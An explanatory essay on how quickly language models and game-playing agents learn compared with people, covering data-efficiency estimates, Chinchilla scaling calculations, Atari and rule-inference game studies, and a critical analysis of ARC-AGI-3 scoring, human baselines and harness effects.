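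The human figure may be somewhat high, and a lower one would widen the gap. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year for children, or 36 to 126 million by age 18.

One objection is that evolution did the human equivalent of pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training. Patel replies that the genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold the result, since a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. The genome's capacity is even smaller, at 750 megabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters is one of four and so carries two bits. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for learning and good goals to learn towards, and that the equivalent of training happens within a lifetime.

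This argument rules out storing a trained brain in the genome, but a short instruction can still save a lot of learning. Picking one learning rule out of a million takes only 20 bits. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong essay, describes a model that researchers first trained on 160 million tokens of patterns from cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to simple rules. The model then learned from ordinary data 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation, and did better than one first trained on ten times as much web text. A very short program can therefore provide a useful head start, though a factor of 1.6 is tiny compared with 200,000.

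Another objection is that people also see, hear and touch things. Patel puts all of this at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The LessWrong essay's estimate is more than a thousand times higher. It assumes that each optic nerve has a million fibres, each carrying about 10 bits a second, and adds only 20% for the second eye. On these assumptions, a child has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12, 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. The two estimates are so far apart because there is no agreed way to convert vision into tokens, and much of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment before.

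Patel's better reply is that blind and deaf people lack much of this input and are just as intelligent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point in a comment on the LessWrong essay, and estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data. The total amount of sensory data therefore explains human learning poorly. But a blind child still handles objects and moves among them, and may learn things from this small part of the data that a model can only infer from text.

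### How much data could a bigger model save?

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain has far more synapses (connections between neurons) than any current model has weights. Patel replies that even unlimited size would cut the data needed only about tenfold. The calculation uses a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

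$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other two terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited data.

The cost of training is roughly proportional to N times D. For a fixed cost, the loss is lowest when

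$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With unlimited parameters, the size term disappears. The amount of data can then fall from D to D′ before the loss returns to its old value:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,\beta}} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

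Only the two exponents matter, and the Chinchilla paper gives them as 0.34 and 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a graph and found that the published formula fitted them badly, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to another data set.

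| Source of the exponents | α | β | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla paper | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1-fold |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 7.1-fold |

Patel's estimate of a tenfold saving is therefore slightly too high, and a finite brain would save less. Patel assumes that a frontier model has 5 trillion parameters and a brain has 100 trillion synapses. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the formula gives only a four- or fivefold saving.

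The result depends on starting, as Patel specifies, from a model whose balance of size and data minimizes training compute. Developers often train smaller models on much more text because small models cost less to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 at the optimum. To match a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, a model with unlimited parameters would need about 80 times less data using the Chinchilla paper's unrounded constants, or 180 times less using the corrected ones. Even with the larger reduction, it would need 110 billion tokens, over 500 times a person's 200 million.

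All these figures rely on extrapolating the formula a long way. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse the further the target models were from those used to fit it, and the calculation here extends to an infinitely large model. People don't fit on the curve either. According to the LessWrong essay, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token in 2022, so a person never reaches the loss that the calculation holds constant. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". The calculation does show that size alone won't close the gap with people for models trained in the usual way, but it can't place people on any curve.

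### Learning from a child's share of words

The formula also assumes that a model reads its data once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports earlier findings that repeating text up to four times is almost as good as using new text. Kim and colleagues asked how much more a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens, the same number as in Patel's estimate for a person, with unlimited computation. They repeated the text up to 16 times and kept the model from memorizing it by using a penalty on large weights up to about 30 times stronger than usual. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, they estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their method.

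Nobody has shown that that saving can be multiplied by Patel's factor of ten, but even if it could, Llama 4 Scout would still need about 4,000 times as much text as a person. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a later study on Patel's site, compared public training methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025 and found that better methods have contributed less to recent progress than better data, at least in small models.

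Byrnes objects to counting a model's reuse of data as a human-like saving. When people replay a memory, they mostly stop attending to their surroundings, so the replay takes time they could have spent taking in something new. A model that reads the same text 16 times has still practiced 16 times, which is a good reason to report both the amount of new data and the total amount of practice.

The BabyLM Challenge trains language models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another, and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the most consistent gains came from changes to model design and training goals, careful preparation of the text, and better settings. *Findings of the Second BabyLM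 Challenge* (2024) reports further progress in learning from text, but models still struggled to use pictures.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that entrants compete on tests of syntax, so much of this progress concerns grammar. Models also use their trillions of tokens to learn a great deal that no child knows, so Patel's ratio probably overstates how inefficiently they learn language itself.

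### What a trained model already knows

A trained model has prior knowledge, however inefficient its training was. The LessWrong essay points out that frontier models often learn a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading the documentation once. Dubey's agent had no comparable prior knowledge. On this view, a model's training corresponds to a person's upbringing, and the fair comparison begins when both are first given the new task.

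Patel answers that models remain inefficient even from that point. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a trained model to have. These experts supply material for further training, whereas the essay's examples are of in-context learning, and a model can be quick at one and slow at the other.

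### Which starting point suits which question?

A learning curve that starts at the first trial, with no correction for prior knowledge, is the right measure of what a system can do with an unfamiliar task today. A company hiring a programmer doesn't discount what they learned at school, and a model that has read every relevant manual is just as useful whether it needed one reading or a thousand. The same measure suits an assessment of danger, because an attacker would use the model's prior knowledge too.

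Counting a learner's experience from birth or the start of training suits questions about the learning process, such as whether a developer could teach a model a skill for which little data exists. Chollet's measure also counts prior knowledge against a learner. Both counts should start at the same point. The popular comparison of a teenager's 20 hours of driving lessons with a self-driving car's millions of miles instead starts the human's count at the first lesson and the machine's at random weights. Patel adds the teenager's 16 years of physical experience and still finds a gap of three to four orders of magnitude.

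Byrnes suggests a cleaner test, in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes argues that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because otherwise somebody would already have built a self-driving car that way. The essay partly disagrees, giving a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run either test.

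Evolution helps explain why people learn quickly. It could also help estimate how much search it would take engineers to find equally good learning rules. But researchers can't use it to set a human baseline, because there is no sensible way to add millions of generations of selection to a player's first minute with a game.

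## How fast do people and machines learn unfamiliar games and objects?

People usually work out an unfamiliar video game within minutes. In 2015 the best game-playing programs needed weeks of play. By 2026, language models that reason in text needed about as many moves as people to win a new level for the first time, though they were slower to win the same level again.

### Thirty-eight days of practice

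In 2015 Google DeepMind presented the deep Q-network, a reinforcement-learning program that learned 49 Atari games from only the screen and the score. It played at or above the level of a professional games tester on 29 of them. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, while DeepMind trained a new network for each game on the equivalent of 924 hours of play.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues used one of the network's failures to argue that it might be learning differently from people. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding bears and birds. After 924 hours the network scored less than 10% of what the tester did. An improved version scored below 3.5% after two hours (random play gets about 1.5%), 19% after 116 hours, 46% after 231 and eventually 83%. Two of Lake's team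 watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game. Within 20 minutes both had beaten the tester's average of 4,335 points, scoring 7,810 and 6,710. Each of their scores came from a single good session, while the tester's was an average of 30, so the comparison is little more than an anecdote.

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited 127 people online and asked each to play one of four unfamiliar Atari games for at least 15 minutes. People beat random play within the first minute, and on three of the games they reached the tester's level in the time allowed. The curves somewhat overstate people's performance, because each point is a player's best score so far, while the tester's level is an average. On two of the games, Amidar and Stargunner, an improved deep Q-network learned more slowly than people but eventually levelled off at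 a higher score.

The team also gave separate groups of Frostbite players different information before they started:

| Condition | Players | Average score in the first game |
|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 71 | 356 |
| Birds, fish and other creatures blurred | 63 | 417 |
| Watched a good player for 86 seconds | 72 | 1,144 |
| Read the instruction manual | 72 | 1,848 |

Blurring the game made no detectable difference, whereas Dubey and colleagues' players slowed down a lot when objects became plain blocks. But the blurred game still had recognizable water, ice and igloos, and recognizing a bird hardly helps when the birds in the game can push a person around. Watching or reading before playing helped about as much as five minutes of play.

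### Atari on a two-hour budget

Later programs needed far less play. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 actions on each of 26 games, which is 1.85 hours of real-time play according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). That paper lists EfficientZero V2, which learns to predict the game and uses its predictions to plan, as the best program at the time. The usual score is

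$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

so random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1.

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) compares BBF, a program that doesn't plan ahead, with a version that averages the estimates of five such networks. Leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the results, the average score was 0.84 for BBF and 0.96 for the five-network version. A single network about as large as the five combined scored only 0.72, so size alone didn't produce the gain.

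On these games, machines now need about as much play as the tester had. But the benchmark leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory, which were among the hardest for the 2015 network. The newer programs also learn more from each minute of play by replaying it. BBF adjusted its weights twice after every action in this test, while the 2015 network adjusted them once every four actions. If people need only 15 minutes, two hours is still eight times as much play.

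### An agent that infers the rules

Atari games test reflexes and eyesight as well as learning, so many researchers instead use games written in the Video Game Description Language. A few dozen lines specify how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how players win or lose. In the experiments described here, players see coloured blocks on a grid and have to find out which are deadly, which are useful and what the goal is.

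Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tested 300 people on 90 such games, with 20 people playing each game. They also built a program called EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent, which does three things over and over:

- It compares possible sets of rules by how well they explain what has happened so far.
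- It arranges contacts between kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch.
- It simulates its options under the most probable rules and picks a promising plan, with extra credit for reaching subgoals (such as a key) and for getting closer to them.

The comparison of rules uses Bayes' theorem:

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\,p(\theta)$$

Here θ is a complete set of rules, s is everything the agent has observed and a is everything it has done. All sets of rules start out equally probable. Suppose a blue block could be either a wall or a box. If the agent walks into it and it moves, that one collision makes every set of rules in which blue blocks are walls very improbable.

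To compare learners, the team measured efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 500 steps scores 0.01, while one who wins three of the five in 1,000 steps scores 0.0018. The number of levels won enters the formula twice, so getting stuck lowers the score more than being slow does.

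EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and more efficient than people on about two-thirds of them. A deep Q-network was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA and the median person won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. The network took 250,000 steps to win the first two and hadn't won the third after a million. People usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, while the network is still moving at random at that point.

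EMPA had a big advantage, though. Its designers gave it a list of objects and positions instead of a picture, and it searches for rules in a subset of the language the games were written in. With ten kinds of objects there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules, but the right one, or something close to it, is nearly always among them. All of this would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's measure. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit the agent's assumptions less closely.

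Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, extended the same approach to advice. They gave 120 people 15 lives in each of five games. A third of the people learned alone, a third read a message from an earlier human player, and a third read one from a program. The team's own agent weighs rules by

$$P(T \mid E, L) \propto P(E \mid T)\,P(L \mid T)\,P(T)$$

where T is a set of rules, E is experience and L is the advice. A language model estimates P(L | T), the chance that someone who believed those rules would have written that message. "Avoid yellow" therefore favours rules under which yellow kills. Advice helped both people and the agent make key discoveries sooner and with fewer risky contacts. Since people outside the laboratory can often ask someone or read the manual, a human curve from solitary play probably understates how fast they would normally learn.

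### Reasoning models in the same games

Colas's team also tested a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, playing by itself. The model predated training in long chains of reasoning, and Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) later described the results as limited. In *Reason to Play*, they repeated the test with eight reasoning models, five from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family and three from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They compared the models with 32 people whose play and brain activity an earlier team had recorded in a scanner. The test used seven different games, which the paper counts as twelve because five appear in both of its sets of six. Each game has nine levels, and later levels add new rules.

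The models received each state of the game as text, with objects named only by colour and position, and replied with an action. They could reread the whole record of play, including their own earlier reasoning, but their weights stayed fixed. The main measure was the number of steps a player needed to win a level for the first time.

To compare the models with people, the team used the earth mover's distance on a logarithmic scale. For a single quantity such as steps, this amounts to sorting each group's results from quickest to slowest, matching them by rank, and averaging the gaps between their logarithms:

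$$d = \int_0^1 \left|\log Q_{\text{model}}(u) - \log Q_{\text{people}}(u)\right| du$$

Q(u) is the step count at a fraction u of the way up the sorted list. If a model took twice as many steps as people at every rank, d would be log 2, which is 0.69 in natural logarithms and 0.30 in base ten.

The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms. A distance of 3.07 is a factor of about 22 in natural logarithms but nearly 1,200 in base ten. The factors in the table assume natural logarithms, which fit the paper's other results better. When the reasoning models won a level again, their median number of steps ranged from 45 to 88, compared with 32 for people. Those gaps are 0.34 and 1.01 in natural logarithms but only 0.15 and 0.44 in base ten, and the paper reports distances from 0.39 to 0.96 on this measure.

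| Learner | Distance from people, first win | Typical factor | Levels won | Median steps to win again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 75% | 32 |
| Reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 1.3 to 1.9 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 1.6 | 64% | 34 |
| Deep Q-network | 3.07 | 22 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | 25 | – | 40 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was the most human-like at 0.28, and every reasoning model except DeepSeek V4-Flash was closer to people than EMPA was. EfficientZero's 3.22 includes the steps from three easier warm-up levels per game. When those steps are excluded, its median on two games, Helper and Lemmings, was lower than people's, so here too the ranking depends on when counting starts.

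### What the distance leaves out

The distance doesn't distinguish being faster than people from being slower. V4-Pro's median was lower than people's on four of the seven games. In Chase, where the player must catch fleeing birds, it needed 40 steps and people needed 124.

Levels that a player never won don't count towards the distance, which makes weak players look quick. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, won only 12 of 108 levels, yet its median steps to a first win averaged 61 across the games, compared with 73 for people. It probably won only the easy levels, so its low figure isn't evidence that it learns fast.

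The percentages of levels won are also only weak evidence that people are better at these games. People won 75%, while the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, won 70 of 108 levels, or 65%. People moved on after 60 seconds whether or not they had won, so every person got to try every level. A model had to win a level twice in a row before it could try the next, so one hard level could keep it from trying any later ones. An appendix table puts V3.2's average at 87%, apparently because it counts only the levels the model reached. On the other hand, the models could think for as long as they liked between moves, while people had to play in real time.

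The models' slowness on levels they had already won is more informative, because by then they should have known the rules. Botos and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the Qwen models often repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one. The larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it. But every DeepSeek model was also slower than people at winning again, so repetition can't fully explain the slowness.

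For the main results, the prompt also gave the models a general description of how grid games work and some advice on discovering rules. These hints weren't always necessary. In a single run of Zelda, where the player has to take a key to a door, DeepSeek V3.2 learned to play from a prompt that gave only the available actions and the format for replies. It first had to work out which block it controlled. It tried "up", the dark blue block moved up, and it won the level at step 33.

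Written reasoning mattered more. When the team switched it off, the share of levels won fell from 65% to 18% for V3.2 and from 55% to 19% for the largest Qwen model. The smallest model, which had won 11% with reasoning, did not get worse, as every model won at least 13% without it. The test removed both the thinking before each move and the record of earlier thinking, so it can't show which the larger models needed.

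The brain scans add little evidence about learning speed. The models' internal activity predicted activity in the players' brains about ten times better than the reinforcement-learning programs' did, but the correlations were only about 0.07 to 0.10 in visual areas, where they were highest. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation. The team also cleared each model's context before every measurement, so the results concern how the models represent the current state of a game. The team doesn't interpret them as evidence that the models and people learn or plan similarly.

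### Learning to recognize new objects

People also learn quickly to recognize unfamiliar objects, a task that isolates perception from the exploration and planning that games require. In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo had people learn to tell apart pairs of unfamiliar computer-generated objects. They compared people with models that turned each image into a fixed set of features and learned only how to use those features to choose between the objects. Some models predicted the course of human learning fairly well, but they generalized less well than people from one or a few examples.

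In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) found a smaller gap when they matched the conditions for people and networks more closely. Both learned to sort artificial objects into three families, whose members loosely resembled one another, as relatives do. In each of six rounds, both saw the same 36 training images with feedback, then 51 new images without feedback. All six networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to give them something like an adult's experience of objects. The table shows accuracy in the last round for people and in the best round for the networks.

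| Learner | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79% | 75% |
| Three older networks | 92% | 75% |
| Three newer networks | 96% | 83% |

People and networks gained about the same accuracy on new images for each training image they saw. But they differed in the average gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones, which Huber and colleagues call generalization lag. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for people and 4.8 to 25.6 points for the networks. The team concluded that people learn something general from the start, whereas networks first learn the particular training images and generalize later.

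That conclusion may be right, but a network that memorizes its training images quickly will show a large lag even if it also generalizes quickly. The newer networks still had a lag, although they ended up ahead of people on new images. Huber and colleagues also tested only twelve people and analysed seven, after dropping one who started above chance and four who didn't clearly improve. Leaving out slow learners makes people look more efficient than they are.

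### Training weights and learning in context

The difference between training and in-context learning explains much of the contrast in *Reason to Play*. A deep Q-network starts with random weights and changes them a little at a time, so it has to learn slowly both what an object is and what the key does. A reasoning model already knows about keys, doors and games from its training text, so it only needs to find out which familiar possibility applies, and a single line in its record of play can be enough to show this.

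Learning by changing weights can be fast. Huber's networks learned this way and kept up with people because they had already learned to see. EMPA learns quickly without any training on text because its designers specified what form the rules could take. People, EMPA and the reasoning models all begin a game with a good set of possibilities to choose from, though they acquired it in different ways. The Atari programs began without one and partly made up for it by replaying what they had seen.

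Counting steps to a first win favours learners that start with useful knowledge. Systems that learn by adjusting a network's weights can look much better after long practice. On Amidar and Stargunner, people were far ahead of the improved deep Q-network in the first few minutes, but after long training it finished above them.

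## What do the ARC-AGI-3 scores show?

In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on which 100% represents human performance. In November a newer model scored 100%. The dispute over these scores is mostly about which people set the human standard and how much the test lets a model remember between moves.

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, set up a small studio to make the benchmark's 135 games. Each game is displayed on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions (five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell) and no instructions, so part of the task is finding out what the keys do and what counts as winning. In the game ls20, for example, the player moves around a map and has to make a symbol match a target. Certain spots on the map rotate the symbol or change its colour, and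 the player can run out of energy before finishing.

Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial (in ls20, random play wins it about once in 355 tries), and later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced.

The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 back. It tests commercial models on 55 of those, the semi-private set, and reserves the other 55 for a competition. The official scores come from the semi-private set.

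### From actions to a percentage

RHAE, or Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent uses on each level with a human baseline. If the baseline for level l is h actions and the agent finishes in a actions, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\left\{\frac{h^2}{a^2},\ 1.15\right\}$$

An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels carry more weight, in proportion to their number. For a game with n levels, of which the agent finishes the first k, the game score is

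$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term limits the score of an agent that finishes only some levels, however fast it is. The benchmark score is the average of E over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
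|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.15 (4.00 without the cap) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Never finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.46 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 43%. Only four levels were finished, and their weights add up to 10, so the score could not have exceeded 10/15, or 67%.

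The foundation squares the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions to penalize trial and error, so an agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% of the credit, and one that uses ten times as many earns 1%. A middling score is hard to interpret because an agent could get 25% either by winning every game at half the human efficiency or by playing a quarter of the games as well as people and failing completely at the rest. The first agent would be much more general than the second.

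The foundation's paper is inconsistent about the cap. Its text gives a maximum of 115% per level, but its formula squares the 1.15 as well, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's current rules (*ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*) and Banwait's *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) both support the 115% maximum used above. The difference is only about one percentage point in the example, but it matters more for scores near 100%. Both versions let an agent score 100% without matching people on every level. An agent that earns the maximum on levels 1 to 4 can use 20% more actions than the baseline on level 5 under the 115% maximum, or 68% more under the paper's formula.

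The foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. It considers the lost credit negligible because a level finished that slowly earns only 4%, but this overlooks the later levels, which the agent may never reach. An agent that needed six times the human median on level 1 and then matched the median on the other four would score 94% without the cutoff, but 0% if the cutoff ended its game on level 1. A test of learning should probably penalize a slow start less.

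### What "humans score 100%" means

The human results come from 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. The foundation counts 486 participants, all members of the public, who received $115 to $140 for attending plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458. People had one attempt at each game, though they could restart the level they were on. Staff asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

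ARC Prize released records of 342 attempts on the 25 public games. People finished the whole game in 145 attempts, or 42%. Success ranged from 10 out of 10 people in one game to 2 out of 14 in another. One game accounts for 54 attempts, but giving every game equal weight raises the success rate only to 45%.

The launch announcement from ARC Prize (2026) read "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%," but the two figures measure different things. The AI figure is an average efficiency score. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game. Games that fewer than two people finished were sent back to their designers or left out, so the human figure was bound to be 100%.

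The human baseline has a similar bias because it leaves out people who got stuck. ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who finished it, or the higher of the middle two if an even number finished. In the public game ft09, eight of ten people finished level 1 but only four finished level 6. The baseline for level 6 is the third-best result of those four, and level 6 carries six times the weight of level 1. Even if all ten people had matched the baseline on every level they finished, their average score would have been 46%.

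OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI stood to benefit from a low figure, but the calculation for ft09 suggests its estimate is about right. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* had similarly argued that the 100% listed for people on the previous benchmark should have been about 53%.

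The 42% success rate may understate what people can do. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, so many people seem to have given up long before their time ran out. Participants earned $5 for each win and had plenty of other games to try, so it was sensible to move on early.

### The critics' case

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the launch comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its method to get the result it wanted. The post objects that the baseline leaves out people who failed, that it is very noisy, and that squaring punishes anything below human efficiency for no good reason. Because the cap also hides most performance above that level, the post considers the benchmark close to a pass-or-fail test of matching good human players.

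The objection to the human figure is right. The baseline can come from a different person on each level, so "humans score 100%" does not describe the average participant or any particular one. But replacing 100% with 48% would hardly have changed the comparison in March, when the best model scored 0.5%.

Squaring can't explain that low score either. Each level finished before the cutoff earns at least 4%, so a model that finished every level, however inefficiently, would have scored at least that much overall. The early models mostly failed to finish levels at all. A model would score 0.5% if it finished only the first level of one six-level game out of ten, at human efficiency.

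ARC Prize had already made the scoring more lenient. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the rules at launch, when the baseline came from the second-best of ten players and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize found at least one level where an uninformed early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a lucky player could set a baseline that others had no fair chance of matching. It also found that players who beat the baseline on nearly every level still fell short of 100% because of one weak level. To address these problems, ARC Prize switched the baseline to the median player and raised the cap on each level to 115%, but this added only about half a percentage point to scores.

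### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows how the leading scores on the semi-private games changed during 2026. The scores come from two harnesses, which give the model the same games and actions. The standard harness is a minimal interface that lets any model carry forward notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, uses the model developer's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to summarize a long history instead of dropping the oldest part.

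| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |

Most of the dated scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which seems to list each model's best result regardless of harness. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported the two standard-harness scores for November in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Fable's 97.72% is presumably an adapter score, since it is so far above the model's standard-harness score of 79%. If so, Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with adapters,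 so which model learns unfamiliar games better depends on the harness used.

Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The standard test also changed slightly over this period. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a new prompt that explicitly invites models to carry information forward.

GPT-6 Astra's result in September was the first to pass the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures must come from the adapter runs, because a model that efficient could not have scored as low as 62.7%. Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play.

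With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, effort hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". This is puzzling if the adapter works mainly by preserving private reasoning, because the model then has no private reasoning to preserve. Perhaps much of the adapter's gain comes from a better record of the game.

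### What the standard harness threw away

OpenAI had raised the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about the last 42 grids. In a game that takes several hundred moves, it would have lost its record of how the early levels worked.

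OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and the software summarized old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced a sixth as much output. The higher score was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

This casts doubt on some earlier conclusions about how models learn. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had found that models sometimes beat a level without learning the game, and that they noticed what an action did without turning it into a general rule. Those may have been real weaknesses, but if the same harness discarded the models' reasoning, a model could also have worked out the rule and then lost it.

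The foundation kept the harness simple because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, and a skilled enough engineer can build much of the solution into the surrounding software. It had asked researchers to develop harnesses on three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, which let it run code to search its own history. In bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that success with a harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked with, so the tr87 result looks like evidence that a harness can help with an unfamiliar game, though the bp35 result shows that it does not always help.

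According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet later rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report them clearly. Under its current testing policy, the foundation allows both kinds of harness and reports the results separately. Readers can use the standard result to compare models under uniform conditions and the other to see what a working product can do.

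### Schema and the public games

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further than changing a model's memory. Its harness has the model write its theory of the game as a program. The program has to reproduce everything that has happened so far, and the model uses any mismatch to correct it. The model then searches for a plan inside the program, which uses no actions in the game, and carries it out one move at a time. The harness cancels the rest of the plan if the game departs from the program's prediction, for instance if the symbol in ls20 turns blue when the program predicted it would stay orange.

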